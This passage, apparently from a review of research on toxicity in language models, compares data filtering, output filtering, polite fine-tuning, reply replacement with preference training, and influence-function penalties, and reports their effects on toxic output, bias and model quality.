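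These are all Perspective scores, and Perspective was also used to filter the training data. To get an independent measure, Welbl and colleagues recruited 49 annotators to rate 300 completions from each model, with at least three annotators per completion. The annotators judged each completion together with its prompt, so their ratings could capture toxicity that exists only in context. In one example from the instructions, the words "in nice houses" are harmless alone but toxic after "Poor people don't deserve to live". The annotators also rated the filtered models as less toxic than the unfiltered one, and their ratings put the methods in largely the same order as the Perspective scores.

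The annotators' judgments differed from Perspective's scores mainly on the completions it scored as most toxic. Annotators found far fewer of the completions scoring above 0.75 to be toxic than the scores implied, and the gap grew with the strength of the filter. After the strongest measures, most of the completions that Perspective flagged were false positives. The word "gay" occurred in 30.2% of the strictest model's completions that scored above 0.5. The 0.17 in the table therefore overstates how toxic the model was.

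Checking the output was more effective than filtering the training data. Welbl and colleagues had the unfiltered model write up to four completions per attempt and used a separate classifier to choose an acceptable one, or the least toxic if none was acceptable. This reduced the toxicity probability to 0.05 on non-toxic prompts and 0.31 on toxic ones, lower than the strictest training filter achieved. Combining both methods reduced it to 0.01 and 0.08.

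The strictest filter also made the model worse at predicting text. Its loss rose by 34% on documents that scored 0.5 or more. This is partly the purpose of filtering, since a model that assigns abuse a low probability seldom writes it. But its loss also rose by 7% on the documents least likely to be toxic. Overall, the model predicted C4 about as well as an unfiltered model with less than a third as many parameters. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. The mildest filter lowered it only to 48.5%, so a developer could have had much of the reduction in toxicity with only a small drop in accuracy.

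### The cost to minorities

Quality fell most for text by and about minorities. Welbl and colleagues tested their models on Wikipedia sentences about actors and about Americans of different ethnic backgrounds. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about women and men equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but the filtered models did worse on women. The unfiltered model did best on sentences about Hispanic Americans, with a loss of 3.46 compared with 3.68 for European Americans, but filtering harmed predictions for Hispanic Americans the most. Filtering therefore introduced a new bias as well as reinforcing existing ones.

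Filtering also widened the gap between dialects. On tweets in African American English, the unfiltered model had a loss of 5.53 per token, compared with 4.77 for White-aligned English. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so these losses correspond to perplexities of about 250 and 120. Predicting the next token was equivalent to choosing among 250 equally likely options in the first dialect and 120 in the second. This gap existed before filtering because C4 contains so little African American English, partly as a result of the blocklist.

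Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found that a range of detoxification techniques made language models less useful for African American English and for text that mentioned minorities. They gave detoxified models prompts that were in different dialects or mentioned particular groups, and assessed the output with automatic measures and human raters. They attribute the harm to spurious correlations in the datasets used to train toxicity classifiers. These correlations help a classifier predict the labels in its training data but have nothing to do with what makes a text toxic.

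Abusive comments often mention minorities, so a classifier can give a harmless sentence a higher toxicity score because it contains a word like "gay". In a hypothetical dataset, 30% of the comments containing "gay" are labelled toxic, compared with 5% of the rest. A classifier that relies on the word alone would give "My brother is gay and lives in Leeds" a score of 0.3. A moderator who removes comments above 0.8 would keep the sentence, but a filter with a threshold of 0.2 would delete it, along with most other ordinary uses of the word. A language model trained on the filtered text would then have few harmless examples to learn from. The same can happen with a dialect if annotators label its expressions as toxic more often.

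Low thresholds make the problem worse. Welbl and colleagues point out that moderators would normally act on scores of 0.7 to 0.9, and that Perspective's developers had concentrated on reducing bias at higher scores. A filter with a threshold of 0.05 or 0.1 uses the classifier where it is least certain and its developers had done less to reduce bias.

The classifier's bias also distorted the measured results. When Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts, the strictest model's toxicity probability, as measured by Perspective, was 0.22 for African American English and 0.14 for White-aligned English. Human raters gave the completions average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, a difference well within the margin of error. The filter reduced toxicity for both dialects, and the apparent gap between them probably came from the classifier.

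A model can also be biased without much change in its loss. Welbl and colleagues proved that if an output filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it raises the loss per token by at most −ln(ε)/n, where n is the length of the text in tokens. Suppose a filter rejects 99 out of 100 texts that mention women. Mentions of women would almost disappear from the output, yet the loss on a 100-token text about a woman would rise by less than 0.05. So although a large gap in loss between groups is good evidence of bias, a model with a small gap may still be biased.

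### Filters of different strengths on C4 and the Pile

Welbl and colleagues tested three thresholds on one corpus. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) made a broader comparison in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretraining 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. They used two corpora. One was a version of C4 without the blocklist, and the other was the Pile, which combines 22 sources, including books, research papers, computer code and web pages. They trained some models on the full corpora and others on versions of each corpus filtered either with Perspective, at thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.3, or with the C4 blocklist.

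The table gives some of their results. The columns for toxic and non-toxic prompts give toxicity probability as a percentage. The last column gives the percentage of all completions that were toxic when the prompts mentioned a gender, race or religion.

| Corpus and filter | Data kept | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Identity prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4, no filter | 100% | 84.6 | 41.8 | 3.9 |
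| C4, above 0.95 removed | 97.7% | 84.3 | 41.9 | 3.9 |
| C4, above 0.7 removed | 85.8% | 71.3 | 34.8 | 2.4 |
| C4, above 0.3 removed | 60.8% | 55.0 | 19.8 | 1.2 |
| C4, blocklist | 78.6% | 74.7 | 31.8 | 2.3 |
| Pile, no filter | 100% | 88.9 | 44.4 | 4.6 |
| Pile, above 0.95 removed | 99.1% | 85.6 | 43.9 | 4.6 |
| Pile, above 0.9 removed | 97.4% | 80.4 | 41.9 | 4.0 |
| Pile, above 0.7 removed | 90.8% | 83.3 | 39.9 | 2.9 |
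| Pile, above 0.3 removed | 60.1% | 78.5 | 31.4 | 2.2 |
| Pile, blocklist | 70.7% | 76.1 | 33.6 | 2.5 |

Filtering again reduced toxic output from models trained on C4. The strictest filter more than halved the share of non-toxic prompts that led to toxic text, and it cut toxic completions of identity prompts by more than two thirds. Filtering the Pile was less effective, especially for toxic prompts, 78.5% of which still led to toxic text even after a filter removed 40% of the data.

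Removing only the most blatantly toxic documents had little effect. On the Pile, filtering at a threshold of 0.95 kept 99.1% of the data and lowered the figure for toxic prompts only from 88.9 to 85.6, with almost no change on the other tests. Even that drop may be due to chance. The figure fell to 80.4 at the next threshold, then rose to 83.3 when Longpre and colleagues removed still more toxic text. They trained only one model per setting, so a difference of about three points is hard to distinguish from random variation between runs. On C4, filtering at 0.95 removed 2.3% of the data and had no visible effect. The models may have learned much of their toxicity from documents with lower scores, or the toxic documents that remained may have been enough to teach it.

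The thresholds in this study are not comparable with DeepMind's. At 0.5, Longpre and colleagues removed 24% of C4, although Welbl and colleagues found that only 0.6% of its documents scored that high. Much of the difference probably comes from the blocklist, which had already filtered DeepMind's copy. The units also seem to differ. The blocklist removed 21% of C4 in this study, which matches the share of tokens rather than documents in the audit by Dodge and colleagues. Toxic documents in C4 are also 2.5 times as long as average, so they make up a larger share of the text than of the documents.

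Models that wrote less toxic text were also worse at recognising toxicity. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned each model to detect toxicity on several datasets and measured how likely it was to rank a random toxic example above a random harmless one. After the strictest filter on C4, this score fell from 84.2% to 75.6% on the hardest dataset, a set of hateful and harmless sentences designed to mislead classifiers. On ToxiGen it fell only from 91.1% to 90.2%. Welbl and colleagues had earlier found a modest drop in the same ability after their strictest filter.

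An inverse filter, which removed the 8% of C4 with the lowest toxicity scores, produced the best toxicity detector on every dataset but also raised the share of non-toxic prompts that led to toxic text from 41.8% to 49.6%. Longpre and colleagues recommend inverse filters for models that will moderate content and suggest that developers use other methods to control toxic output after pretraining. Other researchers have since added toxic posts to the training data on purpose.

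Toxicity filters also lowered accuracy on question-answering tests unrelated to toxicity, by an average of 2.7% at the strictest threshold on C4. Longpre and colleagues caution that the drop may be due to the models having less text to learn from, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because a quality filter removed more than half of C4 and slightly improved the same scores.

### The quality filter that raised toxicity

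Longpre and colleagues removed between 9% and 54% of C4 using a quality classifier that favours text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Google had used the same classifier for earlier models, including PaLM. Models trained on the filtered text answered most types of questions better but, unexpectedly, also produced more toxic text. On non-toxic prompts, toxicity probability rose from 41.8% to between 44.0% and 46.0%. Averaged over the three toxicity tests, the increase was 7% to 11%, depending on the filter's threshold.

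Longpre and colleagues use books to explain why high-quality text can also be toxic. In the Pile, books scored high for quality but contained more profane, toxic and sexual language than other sources. A well-edited novel can include violent threats and explicit scenes, so a filter that selects for book-like prose might raise the share of such text. When the researchers removed books from the Pile, toxic output fell by 6.2% on average, while removing Wikipedia raised it by 4.2%. Luccioni and Viviano's earlier audit found that selecting pages similar to Wikipedia did not reduce hate speech.

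Longpre and colleagues trained a model on C4 after removing the 27% of text with the highest quality scores. Its toxic output rose by 9.7%, about as much as with the ordinary quality filter. If high-scoring text were the whole explanation for the increase, removing it should have made the model less toxic. They conclude that a single quality score cannot explain the behaviour.

The baseline may account for part of the effect. Unfiltered C4 produces toxic completions for 3.9% of identity prompts in the toxicity comparison but 3.4% in the quality comparison. Measured against the higher baseline, the increase from quality filtering shrinks from 7–11% to about 3–6%. The unfiltered model in the quality comparison may have been less toxic by chance, which would make every filtered version look worse, whichever end of the quality scale the researchers removed. The increase on non-toxic prompts remains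 with either baseline. Quality filtering therefore does not protect against toxic output, but the evidence that it causes more of it is weaker than it first appears.

A model trained on C4 with the same amount of text removed at random would have helped show why toxicity rose. If that model's toxicity had also risen, the cause would be the loss of text or a low baseline, not text quality.

### Deleting toxic sentences or rewriting them

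A more recent experiment, reported in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, January 2026), included this kind of control. It used small models trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child of 13 may have encountered. The corpus includes speech addressed to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia, yet automatic detectors classified 3.39% of its sentences as toxic or hateful. The researchers read 200 of the flagged sentences and agreed with the detectors about the vast majority.

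Trhlik and colleagues measured bias, not toxic output, by testing how often a model gave a higher probability to a stereotypical sentence than to its non-stereotypical counterpart. An unbiased model would do so half the time. The models resemble BERT, an older type of language model that fills in missing words instead of writing continuations. A model can give stereotypes a higher probability without ever writing an insult, so the results are only indirect evidence about toxic generation.

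Trhlik and colleagues trained one model on the original corpus and three on altered versions:

- When they deleted all the flagged sentences, bias fell significantly and language ability declined slightly.
- When they deleted the same number of non-toxic sentences, language ability declined by a similar amount, but bias fell less.
- When they had Llama 3.3, a much larger language model, rewrite the flagged sentences in non-toxic language, language ability improved slightly and bias fell only a little.

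Filtering worked here too, at least against bias. Removing toxic sentences reduced bias more than removing an equal number of other sentences at random, which indicates that the toxic sentences themselves contributed to it. The models are tiny by current standards, and Trhlik and colleagues recommend confirming such results on larger ones. They repeated a related experiment on gendered words from four random starting points and got similar results each time, so random variation between runs is a less likely explanation here than for the small differences on the Pile.

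The weak effect of rewriting is harder to explain. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that Llama may have added its own style and biases to the corpus. Another possible explanation is that Llama was instructed to make each sentence non-toxic without changing its meaning. It could follow that instruction by turning "Those people are filthy thieves" into "People from that community are often dishonest". Without the insult, the new sentence might well pass a toxicity filter, but a model trained on it can still learn the stereotype.

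## Chatbots that answered harmless comments with abuse

The models in the filtering experiments continued a text from its opening words. Chatbots instead learn to reply, from examples that pair a comment or conversation with the message that came next. In 2022, security researchers found that early chatbots sometimes answered harmless comments with abuse, even one that its developers had fine-tuned on polite conversation.

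### A test with comments from 4chan and Reddit

Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022), in *Why So Toxic?*, tested two public chatbots, both pretrained on Reddit conversations. Developers then fine-tuned BlenderBot-small, which has about 90 million parameters, on dialogues that crowdworkers had written to be engaging, knowledgeable and empathetic. They fine-tuned TwitterBot, which has more than 700 million, on tweets.

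The researchers sent each chatbot samples of a million comments from 4chan's Politically Incorrect board and from Reddit's forums funny, movies, politics and worldnews. Each comment was 5 to 20 words long, and the chatbot saw it without the rest of the thread. Perspective scored comments and replies separately, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as toxic. Every pair therefore falls into one of four groups. For 4chan comments and BlenderBot-small, the shares were:

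| | Toxic reply | Non-toxic reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comment | 3.17% | 24.98% | 28.15% |
| Non-toxic comment | 5.21% | 66.64% | 71.85% |
| Total | 8.38% | 91.62% | 100% |

The text of the paper describes the 5.21% as a share of toxic replies, but it is a share of all pairs. More toxic replies followed non-toxic comments than toxic ones, simply because non-toxic comments were about 2.5 times as common. A non-toxic comment drew a toxic reply in 5.21 / 71.85 = 7.3% of cases, and a toxic comment in 3.17 / 28.15 = 11.3%. The same calculation for the other forums gives these rates of toxic replies:

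| Source of comments | BlenderBot-small, non-toxic comment | BlenderBot-small, toxic comment | TwitterBot, non-toxic comment | TwitterBot, toxic comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan | 7.3% | 11.3% | 3.7% | 15.3% |
| Reddit, funny | 0.6% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 9.3% |
| Reddit, movies | 0.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 8.1% |
| Reddit, politics | 1.2% | 6.5% | 1.7% | 13.1% |
| Reddit, worldnews | 0.8% | 5.0% | 1.4% | 10.9% |

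Toxic comments were more likely to draw toxic replies in every case. The 7.3% is an outlier, since non-toxic Reddit comments drew toxic replies less than 2% of the time. TwitterBot was the more toxic model in nine of the ten comparisons, but the models differ in size as well as in fine-tuning data, so the tweets may not explain the difference in toxicity.

### Questions about race and politics

Si and colleagues counted the words and phrases in non-toxic 4chan comments that had drawn toxic replies from BlenderBot-small. The most frequent, such as "trump" and "white people", concerned race, gender and politics. Many of the comments were questions. Because the researchers counted only these comments, the results don't show how often similar questions drew harmless replies.

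Some of the questions were generic. When asked "What was their conversation about?", which has a toxicity score of 0.051, BlenderBot-small replied "it was about how you are a bad person." Si and colleagues suggest that when a generic question contains a rare word, the model may produce more or less random text that happens to be toxic. Some replies do look like malfunctions. When a user who supported Israel asked whether the chatbot did too, it replied "goodbye bye you crazy person are nuts! goodbye bye".

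Three authors labelled 950 comments and replies to check Perspective's accuracy. By majority vote, they judged only 53% of the sentences Perspective had flagged to be toxic, and Perspective had flagged 64% of the sentences they judged toxic. The sample included comments and chatbots from another part of the study, so these error rates apply only roughly to the main results.

If these error rates held for the 4chan comments, about 12% of the comments that Perspective rated non-toxic would in fact be toxic. If those comments drew toxic replies as often as the flagged ones did, they would account for only about 1.3 of the 7.3 percentage points. Applying the same error rates to the replies would lower the 7.3% to about 6%, because false alarms slightly outnumber misses. The chatbot therefore probably did answer harmless comments with abuse, though somewhat less often than the raw figures suggest.

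### Polite fine-tuning after pretraining on Reddit

"Non-toxic" describes the comments Si and colleagues sent to the chatbots, not everything the chatbots were trained on. The study shows that BlenderBot-small could still be abusive after fine-tuning on polite dialogue, but not that benign training text caused the abuse, because the Reddit conversations used for pretraining contained many insults. Separating the effects of the two kinds of data requires comparing versions of the same model trained with and without each.

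*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) compared a 2.7-billion-parameter version of Facebook's BlenderBot before and after fine-tuning on polite dialogues. When the model responded to Reddit conversations, a safety classifier flagged 19.3% of its replies before fine-tuning and 10.0% after. When it responded to polite conversations written by crowdworkers, the share fell from 8.1% to 1.8%.

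Fine-tuning made no clear difference when people deliberately provoked the model. The researchers used 180 conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to goad chatbots into saying something offensive. Human judges considered 57.2% of the pretrained model's replies acceptable, compared with 55.0% for the fine-tuned model, a gap of four conversations. The test may have been slightly unfair to the fine-tuned model, because the crowdworkers had developed their provocations against that model and variants of it.

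Xu and colleagues also filtered the Reddit data before pretraining smaller models with 400 million parameters. They removed every example whose comment or reply triggered a safety classifier, which left 70% of the data. The share of the models' replies to Reddit conversations that were flagged fell from 15.9% to 5.8%. Removing all posts by users who were often toxic discarded 70% of the data but lowered the share only to 11.1%, apparently because many otherwise civil people are occasionally abusive.

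Much of the abuse therefore came from toxic examples in the pretraining data. Polite fine-tuning did not reduce the remainder. The classifier flagged 5.8% of replies from the model trained on filtered comments before fine-tuning and 6.8% after, a difference that could be chance. Xu and colleagues argue that filtering cannot be enough for a chatbot, because a model that has never seen hostile messages has not learned how to answer them and may copy their language.

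### What a pair of comments can teach

A filter that scores each message separately misses text that is toxic only in context. Suppose someone writes "I failed my driving test again" and gets the answer "Nobody who knows you is surprised." Neither message is insulting on its own, so a toxicity classifier might score the comment at 0.05 and the answer at 0.08, and both would pass even a strict threshold of 0.1. A model trained on many such pairs can learn to mock people who admit a failure.

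The same problem arises when a polite reply endorses a hateful remark. A filter that removes both messages when either scores as toxic catches the pair if the remark is openly hateful. But it may leave a calmly worded stereotype and its reply in the data as an example of friendly agreement.

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, collected about 11,000 pairs of comments and replies, mostly from Reddit, to study harm of this kind. Every reply was acceptable by itself, but 5,181 were unsafe when read with the comment before them. The dataset, DiaSafety, covers more than toxicity, with replies that mock the user, agree with toxic remarks, express prejudice, ignore signs of distress or give unqualified medical advice.

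Sun and colleagues tested Perspective on these pairs using the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe replies a detector catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Perspective scored 11.5% on unsafe replies when given only the reply, compared with 48.1% for random guessing. Adding the comment raised its score to 57.7%, partly because some comments contained toxic language, which Perspective could detect without relating the reply to the comment. A classifier that Sun and colleagues trained on their own pairs reached 84.7%, so detectors can learn to recognise how replies relate to comments if trained on suitable examples.

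DiaSafety contains a high concentration of such cases by design, but they are less common in ordinary discussions. In *Toxicity Detection* (2020), people judged 250 random comments from Wikipedia discussion pages with and without the preceding comment, and the context changed the verdict on 13 of them (5.2%). It made some comments seem more toxic and others less. In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021), context mainly corrected verdicts from toxic to non-toxic. Reading comments in context would therefore also save harmless text that a filter now deletes.

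Detectors still struggle to use context. *Calling the Bluff* (2026) describes a test with 60 pairs of short conversations in Chinese and English. Both conversations in a pair ended with the same message, but the earlier messages made it harmful in one and harmless in the other. The detectors classified both versions correctly in at most two pairs and flagged more than half of the harmless conversations. The test was small, and the researchers wrote and labelled the conversations themselves, so it does not measure how often detectors fail in real discussions.

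### Agreement with offensive remarks

Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Just Say No*, had crowdworkers label 2,000 Reddit threads and found that 42% of replies to offensive comments agreed with them, compared with 13% of replies to safe comments. An automatic analysis of 5 million threads showed a similar pattern. This is probably because people who dislike an offensive comment tend to ignore it, so those who reply often agree with it.

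Chatbots trained on Reddit threads reproduced users' tendency to agree with offensive comments. DialoGPT, which Microsoft trained on 147 million Reddit threads, was almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. Its developers had removed threads containing offensive phrases, which seems to have reduced swearing. Only 3.35% of DialoGPT's offensive replies contained a word from a list of profanities, compared with 66.47% of Reddit users' offensive replies. But 179 of its 2,000 replies were offensive. Some insulted a person in ordinary words, and others endorsed an insult.

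Baheti and colleagues also trained models further on replies that their classifier had labelled safe. They tested the models on 500 threads that ended in an offensive comment and measured the results with automatic classifiers. The share of offensive replies fell from 29.6% to 16.0%, but the share that agreed with the offensive comment rose from 13.8% to 18.4%, because selecting only for safe replies did not prevent polite agreement. When the researchers selected training replies that were both safe and neutral, agreement fell to 9.0%, and 18.2% of replies were offensive.

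BlenderBot shows a similar trade-off. In a human evaluation on 250 offensive threads, it gave offensive replies 13.6% of the time, about half as often as DialoGPT, but it agreed with the offensive comment 26.0% of the time, compared with 21.2% for DialoGPT. That difference is only 12 replies and could be chance. But Sun and colleagues independently found the same weakness. BlenderBot was the safest of the three chatbots they tested in every category except agreement with toxic remarks, and they suggest that it may agree with such remarks because it was trained to express empathy.

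Examples from Xu and colleagues make this explanation plausible. When a user made fun of old people, BlenderBot answered "Old people are gross, I agree" and went on to talk about playing with its dogs in the park. A model prevented from using words on a blocklist could still express an offensive opinion in inoffensive words. Blocking these words lowered the share of flagged replies to Reddit conversations only from 10.0% to 9.1% with one list and to 7.9% with another.

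### Filtering compared with better replies

In *Optimus*, Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) tested how much toxicity remains when an imperfect classifier filters fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned two older models and Llama 2 Chat, an assistant that Meta had trained to be safe, on polite conversations mixed with toxic pairs. In one experiment, 30% of the pairs contained offensive replies. In another, 10% came from DiaSafety and involved biased opinions, agreement with toxic remarks or disregard for a user's distress.

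The table shows how often Llama 2 Chat answered toxic messages with toxic replies after fine-tuning on each version of the data. All the remedies in the table use Perspective to find the toxic pairs.

| Fine-tuning data and method | Offensive pairs | Context-dependent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Polite conversations only | 8.8% | 13.1% |
| Toxic pairs added | 50.8% | 59.6% |
| Flagged pairs deleted | 29.0% | 51.7% |
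| Flagged replies replaced with polite ones | 14.9% | 16.9% |
| Replies replaced, then preference training | 6.2% | 7.7% |

Deleting the flagged pairs removed more than half of the added toxicity in the first experiment but less than a fifth in the second. Perspective flagged 84% of the pairs that agreed with toxic remarks, about half of those with biased opinions and only 20% of those that ignored distress. A classifier based on Llama 2 Chat itself did somewhat better in the second experiment, but deleting the pairs it flagged still left a rate of 44.1%. Earlier work found that a chatbot can become toxic even when toxic examples are only 1% of its fine-tuning data.

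Replacing the bad replies worked much better than deleting them, because the model then had examples of how to answer a hostile message. Cheruvu and colleagues had a larger version of Llama 2 Chat write an empathetic reply to each flagged comment. They then added preference training, which uses the polite reply y⁺ and the original toxic reply y⁻ to the same comment x. It adjusts the model π to increase

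log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)],

where π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before this step. The model thus learns to make the polite reply more likely relative to the toxic one. Xu and colleagues had used a simpler form of replacement in 2020, substituting a change of subject for unsafe replies. It cut flagged replies to Reddit conversations from 10.0% to 0.9%, but the chatbot then changed the subject in 66% of them.

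The fine-tuned models in *Optimus* almost never gave toxic replies to non-toxic messages, even without filtering. This differs from what Si and colleagues saw with 4chan comments, probably in part because most of the harmless messages in the *Optimus* fine-tuning data had polite answers. The classifier used to judge the replies missed about 40% of toxic ones, so all the true rates are probably higher.

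Replacement and preference training still depend on finding enough of the toxic pairs. Cheruvu and colleagues weakened their classifier so that it caught only 15% of the pairs that agreed with toxic remarks, the largest group in the second experiment. Even with both methods, Llama 2 Chat gave toxic replies to 46% of toxic messages.

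## Tracing toxic output to training text with influence functions

In 2025, for *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues used the same classifier to filter the training data and to judge the model's output. This is the easiest test for a filter, because abuse that the classifier misses doesn't count against it. If toxicity remains even then, it needs an explanation. The researchers also searched for the training text behind the toxic output using influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less.

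### A filter judged by its own classifier

The researchers trained four models from scratch on a billion tokens of OpenWebText. Three were models of 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open research models. The fourth used the design of Meta's Llama 3.2 and had 1 billion parameters. For the filtered versions, they replaced every training example that Detoxify scored above 0.25 with clean text, so all the models trained on the same amount of text. They filtered another copy of the corpus with a blocklist.

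Each model then generated 25 completions for each of up to 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The researchers scored the completions with Detoxify and with ToxiGen-RoBERTa, a classifier trained to detect implicit toxicity. The table gives the expected maximum toxicity of the smallest model. The last row shows the researchers' own method.

| Training of Pythia-160M | Detoxify, all prompts | Detoxify, non-toxic prompts | Implicit toxicity, all prompts | Implicit toxicity, non-toxic prompts |
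|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 0.557 | 0.350 | 0.538 | 0.366 |
| Blocklist | 0.413 | 0.274 | 0.428 | 0.313 |
| Detoxify filter | 0.339 | 0.233 | 0.386 | 0.290 |
| Penalty on influential tokens | 0.101 | 0.067 | 0.215 | 0.153 |

The Detoxify filter cut toxicity by 39% across all prompts and by a third on non-toxic ones, without making the model worse at predicting ordinary text. But after filtering, 17.6% of non-toxic prompts still led to at least one completion that Detoxify scored at 0.5 or more, compared with 31.9% before.

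The filter reduced measured implicit toxicity less, by 28% over all prompts and 21% on non-toxic ones, as would be expected if Detoxify had left veiled hostility in the corpus. The larger models gave similar results. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, filtering lowered toxicity as measured by Detoxify from 0.585 to 0.375 over all prompts.

### What an influence function calculates

Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over all examples. Suppose that it has found them, and that one example x then receives a little extra weight ε. The minimum shifts, and the new parameters differ from the old ones by approximately

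Δθ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(x).

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss on x, meaning how much that loss changes as each parameter increases. H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It measures how quickly the loss on the rest of the data rises as the parameters move away from their trained values, so x can move the parameters a long way only in directions where that loss rises slowly.

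The next step is to ask what this shift does to a particular output, called the query. A query q consists of a prompt p and a completion c, such as an insult. Multiplying the gradient of the completion's log-probability by the shift, and dividing by ε, gives the influence of x on the query:

I(x, q) = −∇log Pr(c | p)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x).

A positive score means giving x more weight would make the completion more likely. Suppose a model has one parameter, the loss on x has a gradient of −0.6, the log-probability of the insult has a gradient of 0.5, and H is 2. The score is −0.5 × ½ × (−0.6) = 0.15. An extra weight of 0.1 on x would raise the log-probability by 0.015, making the insult about 1.5% more likely.

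The calculation is much harder for a real model. For a model with 160 million parameters, H has about 26 quadrillion entries, so Coalson and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the network's layers as independent of one another. Even so, scoring a billion tokens with the Llama model would have taken 145 hours on one high-end graphics processor. Faster arithmetic and a smaller stand-in model cut this to 7.5 hours. The result is still an estimate, because it holds only for small changes in weight and assumes that training has reached a minimum.

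### Why deleting influential documents did poorly

Because no single insult can represent toxicity in general, Coalson and colleagues built a query from thousands of prompts with toxic completions, averaging the gradients of the completions. The prompts came from a part of RealToxicityPrompts that they did not use for testing. They scored every training example by its influence on this query, deleted the highest-scoring examples and retrained the 160-million-parameter model.

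Deleting up to 10% of the corpus lowered toxicity by no more than 10%. Deleting half of it lowered toxicity by only a third, less than the Detoxify filter had achieved. It also raised perplexity by 21% and cut accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, by 13%. Some of that damage may simply come from training on less text.

Much of the problem lay in what the score rewarded. An insult is also an English sentence, and any page that teaches a model English makes it better at finishing one. High scores therefore went to examples full of punctuation and words like "the". The researchers corrected for this by building a second averaged query from harmless completions and subtracting each example's influence on it. The invented scores below show the effect on two words:

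| Word in the training text | Influence on toxic query | Influence on harmless query | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| "moron" | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Judged by the toxic query alone, "the" looks like the more dangerous word. After the subtraction, "moron" ranks far above it.

Scoring whole examples caused trouble too, since a single score for up to 2,048 tokens can hide a short burst of abuse. Because the loss on an example is the sum of the losses on its tokens, its influence also splits into one score per token. For token j of example i, with ḡ standing for an averaged query gradient, the score is

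S(i, j) = −(ḡ_toxic − ḡ_harmless)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x_ij).

The researchers marked the 1% of tokens with the highest scores. Isolated high scores are often spurious, so they ranked the examples by the number of marked tokens in each and the sum of those tokens' scores. They worked down the ranking, selecting each marked token and the tokens immediately before and after it, until they had 20 million tokens, or 2% of the corpus.

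### A penalty instead of a deletion

Having selected these tokens, Coalson and colleagues left them in the corpus and changed the training objective. With T as the set of selected tokens in an example, the new loss is

L = −Σ(j not in T) log Pr(token j | earlier tokens) + λ Σ(j in T) log Pr(token j | earlier tokens).

The first sum is the ordinary loss. The second has the opposite sign, so training lowers the probability of the selected tokens wherever they occur. With λ = 1, this reduced the expected maximum toxicity of the 160-million-parameter model from 0.557 to 0.101.

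The method is sensitive to its settings. With λ above 1, training became unstable and the models repeated the same tokens indefinitely. Selecting two neighbours on each side instead of one raised the expected maximum toxicity of the 410-million-parameter model back to 0.48, close to the untreated model's 0.57. The penalty also made the larger models somewhat less fluent. Perplexity rose from 18.7 to 22.2 for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia and from 17.8 to 23.0 for the Llama model, while the Detoxify filter left both almost unchanged.

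The researchers argue that penalised models do not form toxic representations at all, and some of their evidence supports this. At the intermediate layers of the penalised 1-billion-parameter model, the average probability of a toxic next word never exceeded 0.004. Another experiment fits their claim less well. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that separates toxic prompts from harmless ones. Shifting the penalised model's activity backwards along its direction raised expected maximum toxicity to 1.0, whereas the ordinary model never exceeded 0.69 under the same manipulation. The penalised model seems to have learned which words to avoid, and that knowledge can also be used to produce them.

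Further training with the penalty also made existing models 3 to 5.7 times less toxic, with little loss of fluency. The largest of these models had 12 billion parameters.

### Whether harmless text caused the remaining toxicity

Models trained on data filtered with Detoxify still produced toxic output. If the filter removed all the toxic text, harmless text must have caused that output. A series of variations on the 410-million-parameter model comes closest to testing whether it did. The table gives toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts and perplexity on web text.

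| Treatment of the training text | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 20.8 |
| Examples flagged by Detoxify removed | 0.197 | 20.6 |
| Influential tokens ignored (λ = 0) | 0.117 | 20.8 |
| Examples flagged by Detoxify penalised | 0.151 | 88.4 |
| Influential tokens penalised (λ = 1) | 0.037 | 21.9 |

Ignoring the influential tokens worked better than removing everything above Detoxify's threshold, although it involved no penalty and affected only 2% of the corpus. The influence scores must therefore have identified text that the filter missed. Coalson and colleagues conclude that their method identifies the text that promotes toxicity better than a standard classifier does.

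The researchers selected the tokens from the unfiltered corpus and did not measure how many lay in passages that Detoxify would flag, so they did not establish whether that text was harmless. They did compare selections made with different models. Two models agreed on 44.6% of the tokens on average, compared with 2% expected by chance, so the scores contain real information. But more than half of the tokens depended on which model did the scoring, and swapping one selection for another changed toxicity by no more than 0.045. The selection is therefore a poor guide to which individual passages are toxic.

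A more ordinary explanation is that the filter missed some toxic text because short insults were diluted in long examples. Detoxify's neural networks also read only about 512 tokens at a time, so if the filter scored each 2,048-token example in a single pass, it would have read only the first quarter of each. The penalty on flagged examples supports the dilution explanation indirectly. It raised perplexity to 88, which suggests that even flagged examples were mostly ordinary text. If so, an example just below the threshold could easily contain some abuse.

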